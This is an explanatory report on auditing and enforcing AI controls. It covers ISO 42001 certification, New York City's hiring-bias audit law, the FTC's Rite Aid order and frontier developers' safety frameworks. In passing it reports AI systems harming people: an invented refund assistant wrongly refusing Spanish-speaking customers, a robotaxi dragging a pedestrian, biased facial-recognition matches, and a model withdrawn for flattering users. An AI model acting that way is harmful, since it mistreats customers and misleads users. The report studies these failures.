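The retailer first chooses the scope, the activities and AI systems that the certificate will cover. According to *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, a guide from the certifier ERM CVS, the scope reflects a company's AI activities and risks, which leaves a lot of room for choice. The retailer might include the refund assistant and leave out the software that sets its prices. Shoppers who saw "ISO 42001 certified" on the website would have no reason to suspect the omission. The retailer also writes its statement of applicability, which gives a reason for each annex control it leaves out.

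The certifier then audits the retailer in two stages. It first reviews the documents and design of the management system, then checks whether the system works in practice, as Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains. Accountants make a similar distinction between design and operating effectiveness, but here the auditor judges how the company manages AI, not how well the AI performs.

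A certificate lasts three years. In the second and third years the certifier returns for a shorter surveillance audit, which covers the clauses on operation, checking and correction plus a sample of the annex controls (Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*). If the auditor examined 12 of the 38 controls on each visit and never repeated one, the other 14 would go unexamined until the full recertification audit.

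Some certificates mean less than others, because a firm can sell them without accreditation. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check that certifiers are competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. It covers auditors' technical knowledge, conflicts of interest, audit length, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. Accredited certification began in 2024–2025, according to *LAAF* (2026), so the earliest certificates probably predate these rules.

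AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says that a new organisation might obtain a certificate before it is fully operational, if it can show that suitable policies, procedures and governance are in place. Its auditor would have little day-to-day work to examine.

### How a certified company can run an unsafe system

Suppose the certified retailer does everything it planned. It assesses the assistant's risks, sets the 1% limit on uncorrected errors, reviews transcripts and reports the results to management every month. In a typical month, 2,500 of the 50,000 conversations are in Spanish, and 12% of those end in an uncorrected error, such as a wrongful refusal, compared with 0.4% of the rest. The total is 300 errors in Spanish and 190 in other conversations, or 0.98% overall. The retailer meets its target, although customers who write in Spanish are 30 times as likely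 to suffer an error.

An auditor could find every record in order and issue an accurate certificate even though the assistant treats some customers badly. The auditor's job is to establish whether the retailer has a suitable process and follows it, which doesn't require testing the assistant with a refund claim in Spanish. A perceptive auditor might ask why the impact assessment doesn't mention language, and the retailer would then have to answer.

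Certifiers are open about this limit. One large certifier, Bureau Veritas, tells clients with certificates for quality, information security and similar standards that the mark covers "your management system, not your products".

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, tried to show how much a passing audit result can leave out. They turned the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 audit questions and used them to assess an invented operator of autonomous vehicles, which conformed on 89.9% of the items. They also scored how well the operator carried out, monitored and improved each practice, and only 34.3% of the conforming items reached their high-assurance category (22.4% to 46.2% under other definitions). Since they invented both the company and the scoring system, these figures illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

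In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed move to the side of the road with the pedestrian still underneath. Remote staff couldn't intervene before it finished. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, had not yet been published, but an auditor at a similar company today could confirm that the company had a procedure for remote assistance and trained staff to follow it. To find out whether staff would intervene soon enough, someone would have to stage an emergency and time the response.

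A certificate may still be useful in court. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) imagine a certified medical company whose AI can schedule tests for patients. They argue that the certificate would be evidence of due care in a negligence claim, but not of whether the AI should have scheduled a particular test. That seems right, provided judges keep the two questions separate. Edelman's work on employment law suggests they may not, since American courts came to accept written procedures as signs of fair treatment.

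### Audits, tests and attestations

People use "audit" for several kinds of check, so a company that has passed one can easily seem to have passed another.

| Check | What the auditor examines | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system audit | Policies, records and routines within the scope | The company manages its AI in an organised way | A system that behaves badly |
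| Technical test | One version of one system | The system rarely fails on the chosen tests | Failures outside the tests, and later versions |
| Attestation at one date | Named controls on that date | The controls exist and have a sensible design | Lapses before or after |
| Attestation over a period | Named controls over several months | The controls kept working | Risks for which nobody wrote a control |

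Accountants issue SOC 2 reports on the controls at software suppliers and other service companies. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often three months to a year.

The difference would matter to the retailer if somebody forgot to lower the assistant's refund limit after a November sale. An accountant who attested to the controls as of 31 October would be correct but would miss the mistake. An accountant who examined July to December would have a good chance of finding it if the limit was one of the controls in the report. Neither accountant would find the errors in Spanish unless the retailer had a control for them.

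A technical test is the natural way to find those errors. New York City's required bias audits of hiring software are technical tests because they examine a tool's results. When Autischer and colleagues tried to assess the fairness of the emotion-recognition system they had rebuilt, they found that the training and test data contained too little information about race and age to do so. A management auditor might have asked only whether the team had a rule about data quality.

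But a technical test won't show whether anyone will repeat it after the supplier updates the model. The retailer's customers would learn most from a test of the current assistant combined with an attestation that the controls around it worked throughout the year. The management certificate would be useful alongside these, though it is a poor substitute for either.

### Who pays the auditor, and who sees the result?

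The company under audit chooses and pays its certifier. A strict certifier may lose clients to a lenient one, particularly if customers ask whether a supplier has a certificate but not who issued it.

Certifiers may also sell related services. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, for example, advertises the standard itself, training, a pre-certification assessment and certification. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets general rules for certifiers, bars them from consulting on management systems but allows general training. The ban prevents the worst conflict, in which a certifier assesses its own work, but the company being audited still pays the certifier. The rules on audit time in ISO/IEC 42006 may help more than they appear to, because they make it harder for certifiers to compete on quick, cheap audits.

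Auditors' access also depends heavily on the client. *ISO 42001 Certification*, by the audit firm CertPro, describes a 30-minute meeting to settle the scope, after which the client gives the auditors its documents, risk and impact assessments, statement of applicability and evidence about controls. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* adds a review with top management and a check on the company's choice of controls. These are reasonable things to examine, but auditors who see mainly what the client selects will struggle to spot what it left out. If the retailer bought its assistant, the model belongs to a supplier that may have no duty to let the auditors test it.

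The client also receives the detailed findings. An outsider normally sees the certificate and its scope, but rarely the faults the auditors found or how long the company took to correct them. A large customer can ask for the audit report and the statement of applicability before signing a contract. The assistant can harm the retailer's shoppers, but they don't have the bargaining power to get these documents.

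### The audit at AstraZeneca

Companies seldom let researchers watch an AI audit. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca and interviewing its staff as it prepared for and went through one. AstraZeneca voluntarily commissioned the audit from an independent party in 2021, for internal purposes.

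AstraZeneca's board published five AI principles in November 2020, including fairness and accountability. The company had more than 76,000 employees and gave its business areas a lot of independence, so it let each one develop its own AI governance as long as it followed the principles. It supported them with a compliance document that broke each principle into more specific statements, and an online playbook on developing, testing and deploying AI. It also set up a board to review high-risk uses and an internal advice service. The audit was the last of these company-wide measures.

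Mökander and Floridi found that the main difficulties were ordinary problems of running a large organisation. The company had to get its business areas to follow consistent standards, decide what the audit should cover, explain the changes to staff and measure whether anything improved. Earlier research on ethics audits had focused on metrics and ways of displaying results, which would have solved few of these problems.

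AstraZeneca's uses of AI ranged from searching for new drugs to analysing medical images and prioritising reports of side effects, so it was hard to decide what the audit should cover. Auditors who covered every use could spend little time on each, while a thorough audit of the image software would reveal almost nothing about how side-effect reports were prioritised. Inconsistent standards across business areas make this worse, because a good result in one area is then weak evidence about the others.

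Outcomes were also hard to measure partly because of the compliance document's wording. Under fairness, it committed the company to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". An auditor can check whether a team considered its data, but would find it hard to fail a team for not trying hard enough. A minimum number of patients from each age group would be easier to audit, though somebody would have to justify the number.

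The study is good evidence that a big company can carry out such an audit, and of the obstacles involved. It can't show whether the audit made any of AstraZeneca's systems safer, because it followed only one company and had no comparison. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), a companion paper based on two years of observation, reports that the company gained valuable feedback on its governance. Three of the paper's authors worked in AstraZeneca's research data office and had helped to build that governance, so they knew it well but were not neutral.

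### Do certificates reduce harm?

Accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is so recent that researchers have had little time to follow certified companies. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust. These gains are poor measures of safety, because a certificate could improve a company's reputation without changing its AI.

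Older management standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality management, have a longer record. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied ISO 9001 in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted it were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and pay grew faster, and their injury rates fell slightly, although their total injury costs did not. The certificate may not have caused the faster growth, because a company that expects to grow has more reason to pay for one.

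OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard since replaced by ISO 45001, is a closer parallel to the AI standard. It also governs a company's processes, and researchers can check its results by counting injuries. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data. They matched each certified workplace with similar uncertified ones and compared how the two groups changed over time. If both groups started with 10 injuries a year, and the uncertified workplaces fell to 9 while the certified ones fell to 7.2, the certified workplaces would have 20% fewer injuries than expected.

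The reduction was 20% for all injuries and illnesses, and 24% for cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties. These are large effects for a standard that doesn't specify which machine guards a factory must install. The method removes fixed differences between workplaces, but it can't rule out a cause that arrived at the same time as the certificate, such as a new manager who cared about safety and would have reduced injuries anyway.

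*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 Danish workplaces certified to this health and safety standard with 12,297 similar ones between 2010 and 2018. The certified workplaces already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification, and a 15% lower risk three years after it, which is practically the same. The certifier Bureau Veritas was therefore premature when it announced, in *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), that the research "eliminates all doubt". Bureau Veritas also reports that an association of certifiers supplied data for that research.

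If certification had cut severe accidents at the certified workplaces by a further 20%, their risk would have ended up about 31% lower than the comparison group's (1 − 0.86 × 0.80). That looks unlikely in Dyreborg and colleagues' data, where the margin of error runs from 3% to 25% lower. But the two studies covered different countries and counted different accidents, so both results could be correct for the workplaces studied.

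A third study suggests that the effect depends on the type of company. Macpherson and colleagues matched 346 firms in Ontario that earned a safety certificate with 310 that didn't. The rate of injuries that kept people off work fell 28% more in the certified firms. There was no reduction in less serious injuries, and no effect in small firms or outside construction. The researchers warned that unmeasured differences between the firms might explain even the result in construction.

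### Safer firms seek certificates

All of this research has to account for selection, because safer companies tend to seek certificates. Viswanathan and colleagues found clear signs of this. According to Bureau Veritas, each additional injury or illness at a workplace was associated with a 21% lower chance of adopting the standard within two years, or 36% lower for cases serious enough to keep someone off work.

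It is hard to tell whether certification makes workplaces safer or safer workplaces seek certification. Dyreborg and colleagues point out that the Danish workplaces may have become safer while they prepared for certification. If so, the standard did reduce accidents, but before the researchers' starting point. To find out, they would need accident records from before each workplace decided to seek a certificate, and national registers seldom record the date of that decision.

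The distinction matters most to a company that is considering certification. If certified companies are safer only because careful companies apply, certification will do little to make a careless one safer. A buyer can benefit as much from selection as from a real effect, because certified suppliers are safer on average in both cases. But the benefit may be modest. At the Danish rates, certified workplaces would have about 86 severe accidents for every 100 at similar uncertified ones, so many certified workplaces must be more dangerous than many uncertified ones.

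AI certificates may well be less informative than these. A factory can count its injuries, and the injured workers are on site to complain. Wrongly refused customers often stay silent, so the retailer's managers could complete the whole checking and correction cycle without learning about the harm. Selection could also weaken. When only keen companies seek a certificate, having one shows that a company is keen, but if large customers start to require one from every supplier, reluctant companies will get it too.

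## Do companies comply when the law requires controls?

Careless companies can skip voluntary certification, but a law that requires controls covers them too, at least in theory. The best-studied AI law of this kind is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to test their hiring software for bias. Few employers have visibly complied since enforcement began in July 2023. Nobody knows how many have broken the law, partly because it lets employers judge whether it applies to them and partly because the city has hardly checked.

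### What New York City requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify people, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains what an employer must do before using such a tool:

- have an independent auditor test it for bias, and repeat this every year
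- publish a summary of the results
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess.

The law puts the duties on the employer, not the vendor, although most employers rent their software and can't see how it works. An auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer hires the auditor, and the city doesn't approve auditors.

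### How to calculate an impact ratio

The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 / 40, or 0.75. That is below four-fifths (0.8), the level below which federal guidelines suggest looking for discrimination. This threshold is a rule of thumb, so a ratio on either side of it doesn't prove or rule out discrimination.

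The ratio can make a tool look fairer than it is. A tool that passes 90% of men and 80% of women has a ratio of 0.89, although it rejects women twice as often.

Employers that use the same tool may also pool their data, even if they hire for different jobs. Suppose ten employers each screen the same number of men and women. Nine pass 40% of each group, while the tenth passes 40% of men and 20% of women. The tenth employer's own ratio of women's to men's pass rates is 0.5, but it can publish the pooled ratio of 0.95 (38 / 40).

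### What happens after a poor result?

According to the department's guidance, Local Law 144 "does not require any specific actions based on the results", so an employer with a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.25, can publish it and keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but different agencies enforce them.

The city therefore requires a control that detects bias but not one that corrects it. The hope is that applicants will avoid biased employers, or that employers will fix their tools to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

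The risk of lawsuits also gives employers a reason to hide a poor result. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. If it publishes nothing, it risks a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. If the employer thinks it has a 2% chance of paying the full amount, its expected cost is about $11,000, far less than the cost of defending a discrimination case.

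### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job seeker could find. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 with jobs in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

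Some of the 95% of employers for which the students found no audit may have complied with the law. An employer might not have used a tool that the law covers, or it might have put its audit where the students didn't look or sent its notices by email. Others may have broken the law because they didn't know about it or decided to hide a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider who finds nothing can't tell which explanation is right.

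We don't know how many employers used a covered tool, so we can't calculate what share of them posted an audit. The 18 that did would be 90% of 20 employers but only 9% of 200.

Employers have a lot of control over that number. The law covers a tool only if its output is the only factor, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrules other conclusions. An employer that gives a software score 51% of the weight and an interview 49% needs an audit, but if it swaps the two weights, it probably doesn't. Outsiders can't check the weights, and managers may not follow them. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

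The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Before the study began, one employer had removed an audit with two ratios below 0.8, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

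Selective publication could easily produce this pattern. If 100 employers audited their tools and published all 60 good results but only one of the 40 poor ones, the public would see 61 audits, 60 of them good. Wright and colleagues couldn't show that this happened, but employers had a reason to withhold poor results and were able to do so.

One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because nobody audits the managers who read the applications instead.

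Most of the employers in the study were ones that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. It also took place only four months after enforcement began, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor. More employers may have complied since.

### The State Comptroller's audit

The city could have answered some of these questions, because it can demand records that students can't. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years of enforcement. The review concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

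The department had reviewed 32 companies' bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The difference suggests that the department's reviews missed most of what a more careful reader would question. It doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because one company could account for several potential violations.

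The choice of companies was a bigger problem than the quality of the reviews. The department took the 32 companies from lists, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. It therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply, and an employer could avoid review by not publishing an audit.

For everyone else, the department waited for complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

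A better hotline would have helped only a little. The department asks people who complain to name the tool and describe any notice they received, but an applicant who got no notice will rarely know that a tool was involved. We would therefore expect few complaints whether nearly every employer complied or hardly any did. The department nevertheless told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

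One reason is that the city gave the job to an agency that wasn't equipped for it. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law, and described its approach as "education-first". But the Comptroller found that the department had largely ignored its own investigation procedures and the city's technology experts, both of which it could have used.

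The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology experts and track when audits are due. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators without them. Those were probably the most important recommendations, because better complaint handling doesn't help find violations that applicants can't see.

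### What changed in 2026

Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took over the department in January 2026 under a new mayor. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools before the department contacts them.

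The department can be tough. According to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), in January it announced a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over minimum pay. One platform agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 workers, and the department introduced monthly reports to catch new violations. The cases Gibson Dunn describes concern pay and fees, though, not hiring software. A minimum wage is also much easier to enforce, since it is a fixed number and the platforms have records of what they paid.

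The city council has not fixed the gaps in Local Law 144. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change private employers' duties.

The federal government has turned against the four-fifths guideline. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said they pressured employers into racial discrimination, because an employer could be liable for unequal results regardless of its likely intent. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency responsible for the guidelines has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them. Employers can still lose cases over unequal results, because the opinion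 doesn't have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out.

New York's auditors will still have to calculate impact ratios, because the city's rules don't depend on the federal threshold. Employers with poor ratios may be more willing to publish them because they have less to fear from federal investigators, but they also have less reason to fix their tools.

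### The Rite Aid order

According to the FTC's complaint of December 2023, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow innocent customers, search them, tell them to leave or call the police. False matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas.

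The FTC's main criticism was that Rite Aid lacked basic controls. It alleged that the company had failed to test the system's accuracy before using it, keep poor-quality photographs out of the database, train staff properly, or track how often the matches were wrong. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores, but it agreed to settle.

The resulting order banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the photographs and any algorithms built from them. If the company later used a similar system, it would have to assess the risks in writing, test for accuracy and bias, train its staff, tell customers when it acted against them because of a match, and investigate their complaints.

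| | Local Law 144 | Rite Aid order |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employers that decide their tool is in scope | One named company |
| When it applies | Before the employer uses the tool | After the alleged harm |
| What testing must cover | Sex, race and ethnicity | Accuracy and bias, including the harm from false matches |
| After a poor result | Publish it | Fix the problem or stop using the system |

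The last row is the most important difference. Under the order, a serious problem found in testing would have had consequences for the system as well as the company's website.

However, the case is weak evidence that such orders work. Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition three years before the settlement, and it closed its last stores in 2025, before the ban expired, so there is no way to know whether it would have run the new controls properly. The FTC also accused the company of violating a 2010 order that required a data security programme.

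### When a published promise becomes enforceable

The FTC called Rite Aid's use of facial recognition *unfair*, meaning it caused customers substantial harm they couldn't reasonably avoid. The FTC Act also bans *deceptive* practices, and a company can break that rule just by publishing a false claim. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company intended to mislead anyone.

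Bans on deceptive practices make a voluntary AI principle partly enforceable. In 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias. No law had required IntelliVision to make that claim, but once it did, it needed evidence. Under the settlement, it may not make such claims without competent testing. New York City's consumer protection law also bans deceptive practices, so the department that enforces Local Law 144 could bring similar cases.

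The online retailer's promise to treat every customer fairly would be hard to enforce in this way, because a court might see it as a vague boast. If the retailer wrote that "a trained employee reviews every refused refund", a regulator could ask for records of those reviews. A more specific promise is more useful to customers but carries more legal risk if it is false.

Deceptive-claims law gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, which may help explain why so few publish details of their controls. A company that learns its claim is false can comply by improving its conduct or by deleting the claim, and deleting it is usually cheaper. The law is therefore good at stopping false statements, but it can't make a company that makes no claims adopt a control. Legislators can close part of this gap by requiring publication, as some have done for the safety frameworks of companies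 that build the most capable models.

### Duties that apply in December 2026

Several broader laws will eventually require businesses that use AI to have specific controls, but legislators have postponed or weakened many of the duties.

The European Union has banned some AI practices since February 2025, including using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Since August 2026, deployers have also had to tell people when they use permitted emotion-recognition systems on them, and to disclose deepfakes. Heavier duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply by now but will not start until December 2027. Deployers will then have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs.

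None of the duties in Colorado's replacement law applies yet. The required notices and human review are due to start in January 2027, unless the legal challenge delays them.

Illinois has moved faster. Since January 2026, employers there have had to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and may not use it in a discriminatory way, Cunningham and Witt (2026) report. New York City's law only requires employers to measure and publish discriminatory outcomes. In December 2026, an employer that ranks applicants with AI has a clearer AI-specific duty in Illinois than in Colorado or France, though older discrimination laws apply in all three.

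The delays may also make companies slower to prepare for the next deadline. A business that prepared early for Colorado's original act spent money on duties that the state then dropped, so its managers could reasonably decide to wait next time.

### What makes a legal duty change conduct?

The best evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) found that the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited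 then cut their pollution.

The same law applied to both groups, so the difference must have come from who chose and paid the auditors and whether anyone checked their work. Gujarat's old system closely resembled the one in New York City, where employers choose their own auditors and almost nobody has repeated the tests. However, smoke is easier to measure than fairness, and Gujarat's regulator could punish factories that exceeded the limit.

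The other cases suggest further conditions, though they are too few to prove much. The delivery platforms had to meet a fixed minimum and couldn't easily claim it didn't apply to them. Rite Aid would have had to fix or abandon a system that failed its tests. Employers under Local Law 144 could decide that the law didn't cover them, publish a poor result without acting on it, or publish nothing with little risk of getting caught.

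Wright and colleagues suggest that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the score, and that employers send their audits to a public register. Both changes would make it much easier to see which employers hadn't complied. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, which would attach consequences to the audit results. But without better checks, a minimum could give employers with poor ratios another reason to hide them.

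The city could find out how many employers comply without passing a new law. Its commissioner can issue subpoenas, so the department could pick 100 large employers at random and ask each one what software it uses to rank applicants, how much weight the score gets and where the audit is. If all 100 were complying, the department could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of large employers were breaking the law.

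## Do AI developers keep their own safety commitments?

The companies that build the most capable AI models have mostly written their own safety rules, unlike New York's employers, who have to follow rules the city wrote. The AI companies promised to test for dangerous abilities and to hold back models they can't make safe. As far as outsiders can tell, the leading developers do much of what they promised, but several have weakened the promise that would be most expensive to keep, which was to stop work if the safeguards weren't ready.

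### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's commitment to apply specified safeguards when its models reach specified capabilities. Anthropic published the first one in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have such a framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. It concerns abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so the flattering model that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 fell outside it. For cybersecurity, it works in four steps:

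1. OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model is "High" if it could, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is "Critical" if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.
2. Staff test each model during development and before release to see whether it has reached either threshold.
3. A High model needs strong security, and protection against misuse before the public can use it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and until OpenAI has specified them it must "halt further development".
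4. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

This commitment is much more like the lender's hold on refusal letters than a promise to develop AI responsibly. It specifies a failure, a trigger, a measure and the people who decide. If OpenAI released a model rated High with no protection against misuse, outsiders could fairly say it had broken its commitment.

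The developer still has a lot of discretion, including in its testing. Nobody can measure how close a model is to helping someone build a biological weapon the way the online retailer can count wrongly refused refunds. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

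OpenAI decides when its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and its leaders can overrule their advisers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision. Any developer can also rewrite its safety framework.

### The White House commitments

Before most of these frameworks existed, the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had done by the end of 2024. It turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a point only where a company's own public documents showed that it had done what it promised.

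The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies average 17%.) Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams.

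A company with a low score could reasonably object that the scores depend on public disclosure, which only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required. A company could guard its model weights well, keep quiet for security reasons and score zero. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had met each of the three requirements on weights publicly. The others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

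Some scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they had no models that produced either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, but its internal rules let its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. A search of public documents would not have found those rules.

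The wording of the commitments was also a problem. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them before the team settled the rest. They would have agreed on about half by guessing at random, because about half of the answers were "yes". If researchers using the same questions disagree on about a quarter of the answers, a company can easily argue that it kept a promise its critics think it broke.

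### The AI Safety Index

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collected evidence on nine developers from public documents and a company survey up to 3 June 2026. Seven reviewers then graded the companies from A to F in six areas. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

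In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic got a C+ (2.66), and OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, on a scale where a B is worth 3. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026).

These grades measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. A company that promised very little could keep every promise and still get a failing grade. DeepSeek has published no framework, so it has no thresholds that it could fail to follow.

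Google DeepMind said its safety work went well beyond what the July 2025 edition of the index captured. That is probably true of every company in the index, although the survey gives them a chance to fill the gaps. A better objection is that the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C+ means the reviewers agreed or is roughly the average of an A and a D. Some reviewers have also publicly accused the companies of racing ahead recklessly, and may grade more harshly than other experts would.

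The specific criticisms are more useful than the grades because readers can check them against the frameworks. The reviewers found that xAI had thresholds but no procedure linking a breach to a release decision. They also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger levels.

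### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google wrote the principles after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared their values should work together. In the new principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

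Google's old list of prohibited uses was unusually easy to check, because a journalist could ask whether the company had sold AI for use in a weapon. Showing that a company's oversight wasn't "appropriate" is much harder. Google changed its promise openly, so it didn't deceive anyone, but employees who had joined because of the old promise had no way to hold the company to it.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Google DeepMind published the second version of its safety framework on the same day that Google's list disappeared, so the list's removal doesn't mean that Google was abandoning its safety rules in general.

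### What changed in the frameworks

The three leading developers have since revised their frameworks several times, usually adding some safeguards and loosening others.

| Revision | Added or strengthened | Weakened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March and May 2025 | New thresholds for weapons development and automated AI research | One security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
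| OpenAI, April 2025 | A separate category for AI that improves itself | Manipulation is no longer a tracked risk; a rival's release can justify looser limits |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation; more oversight of internal use | The index's reviewers describe "backsliding" on pausing, without tying it to one version |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Public safety goals, regular risk reports and some outside review | The promise to pause whatever competitors do |
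| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A new set of tracked capability levels and a higher security standard | As above |

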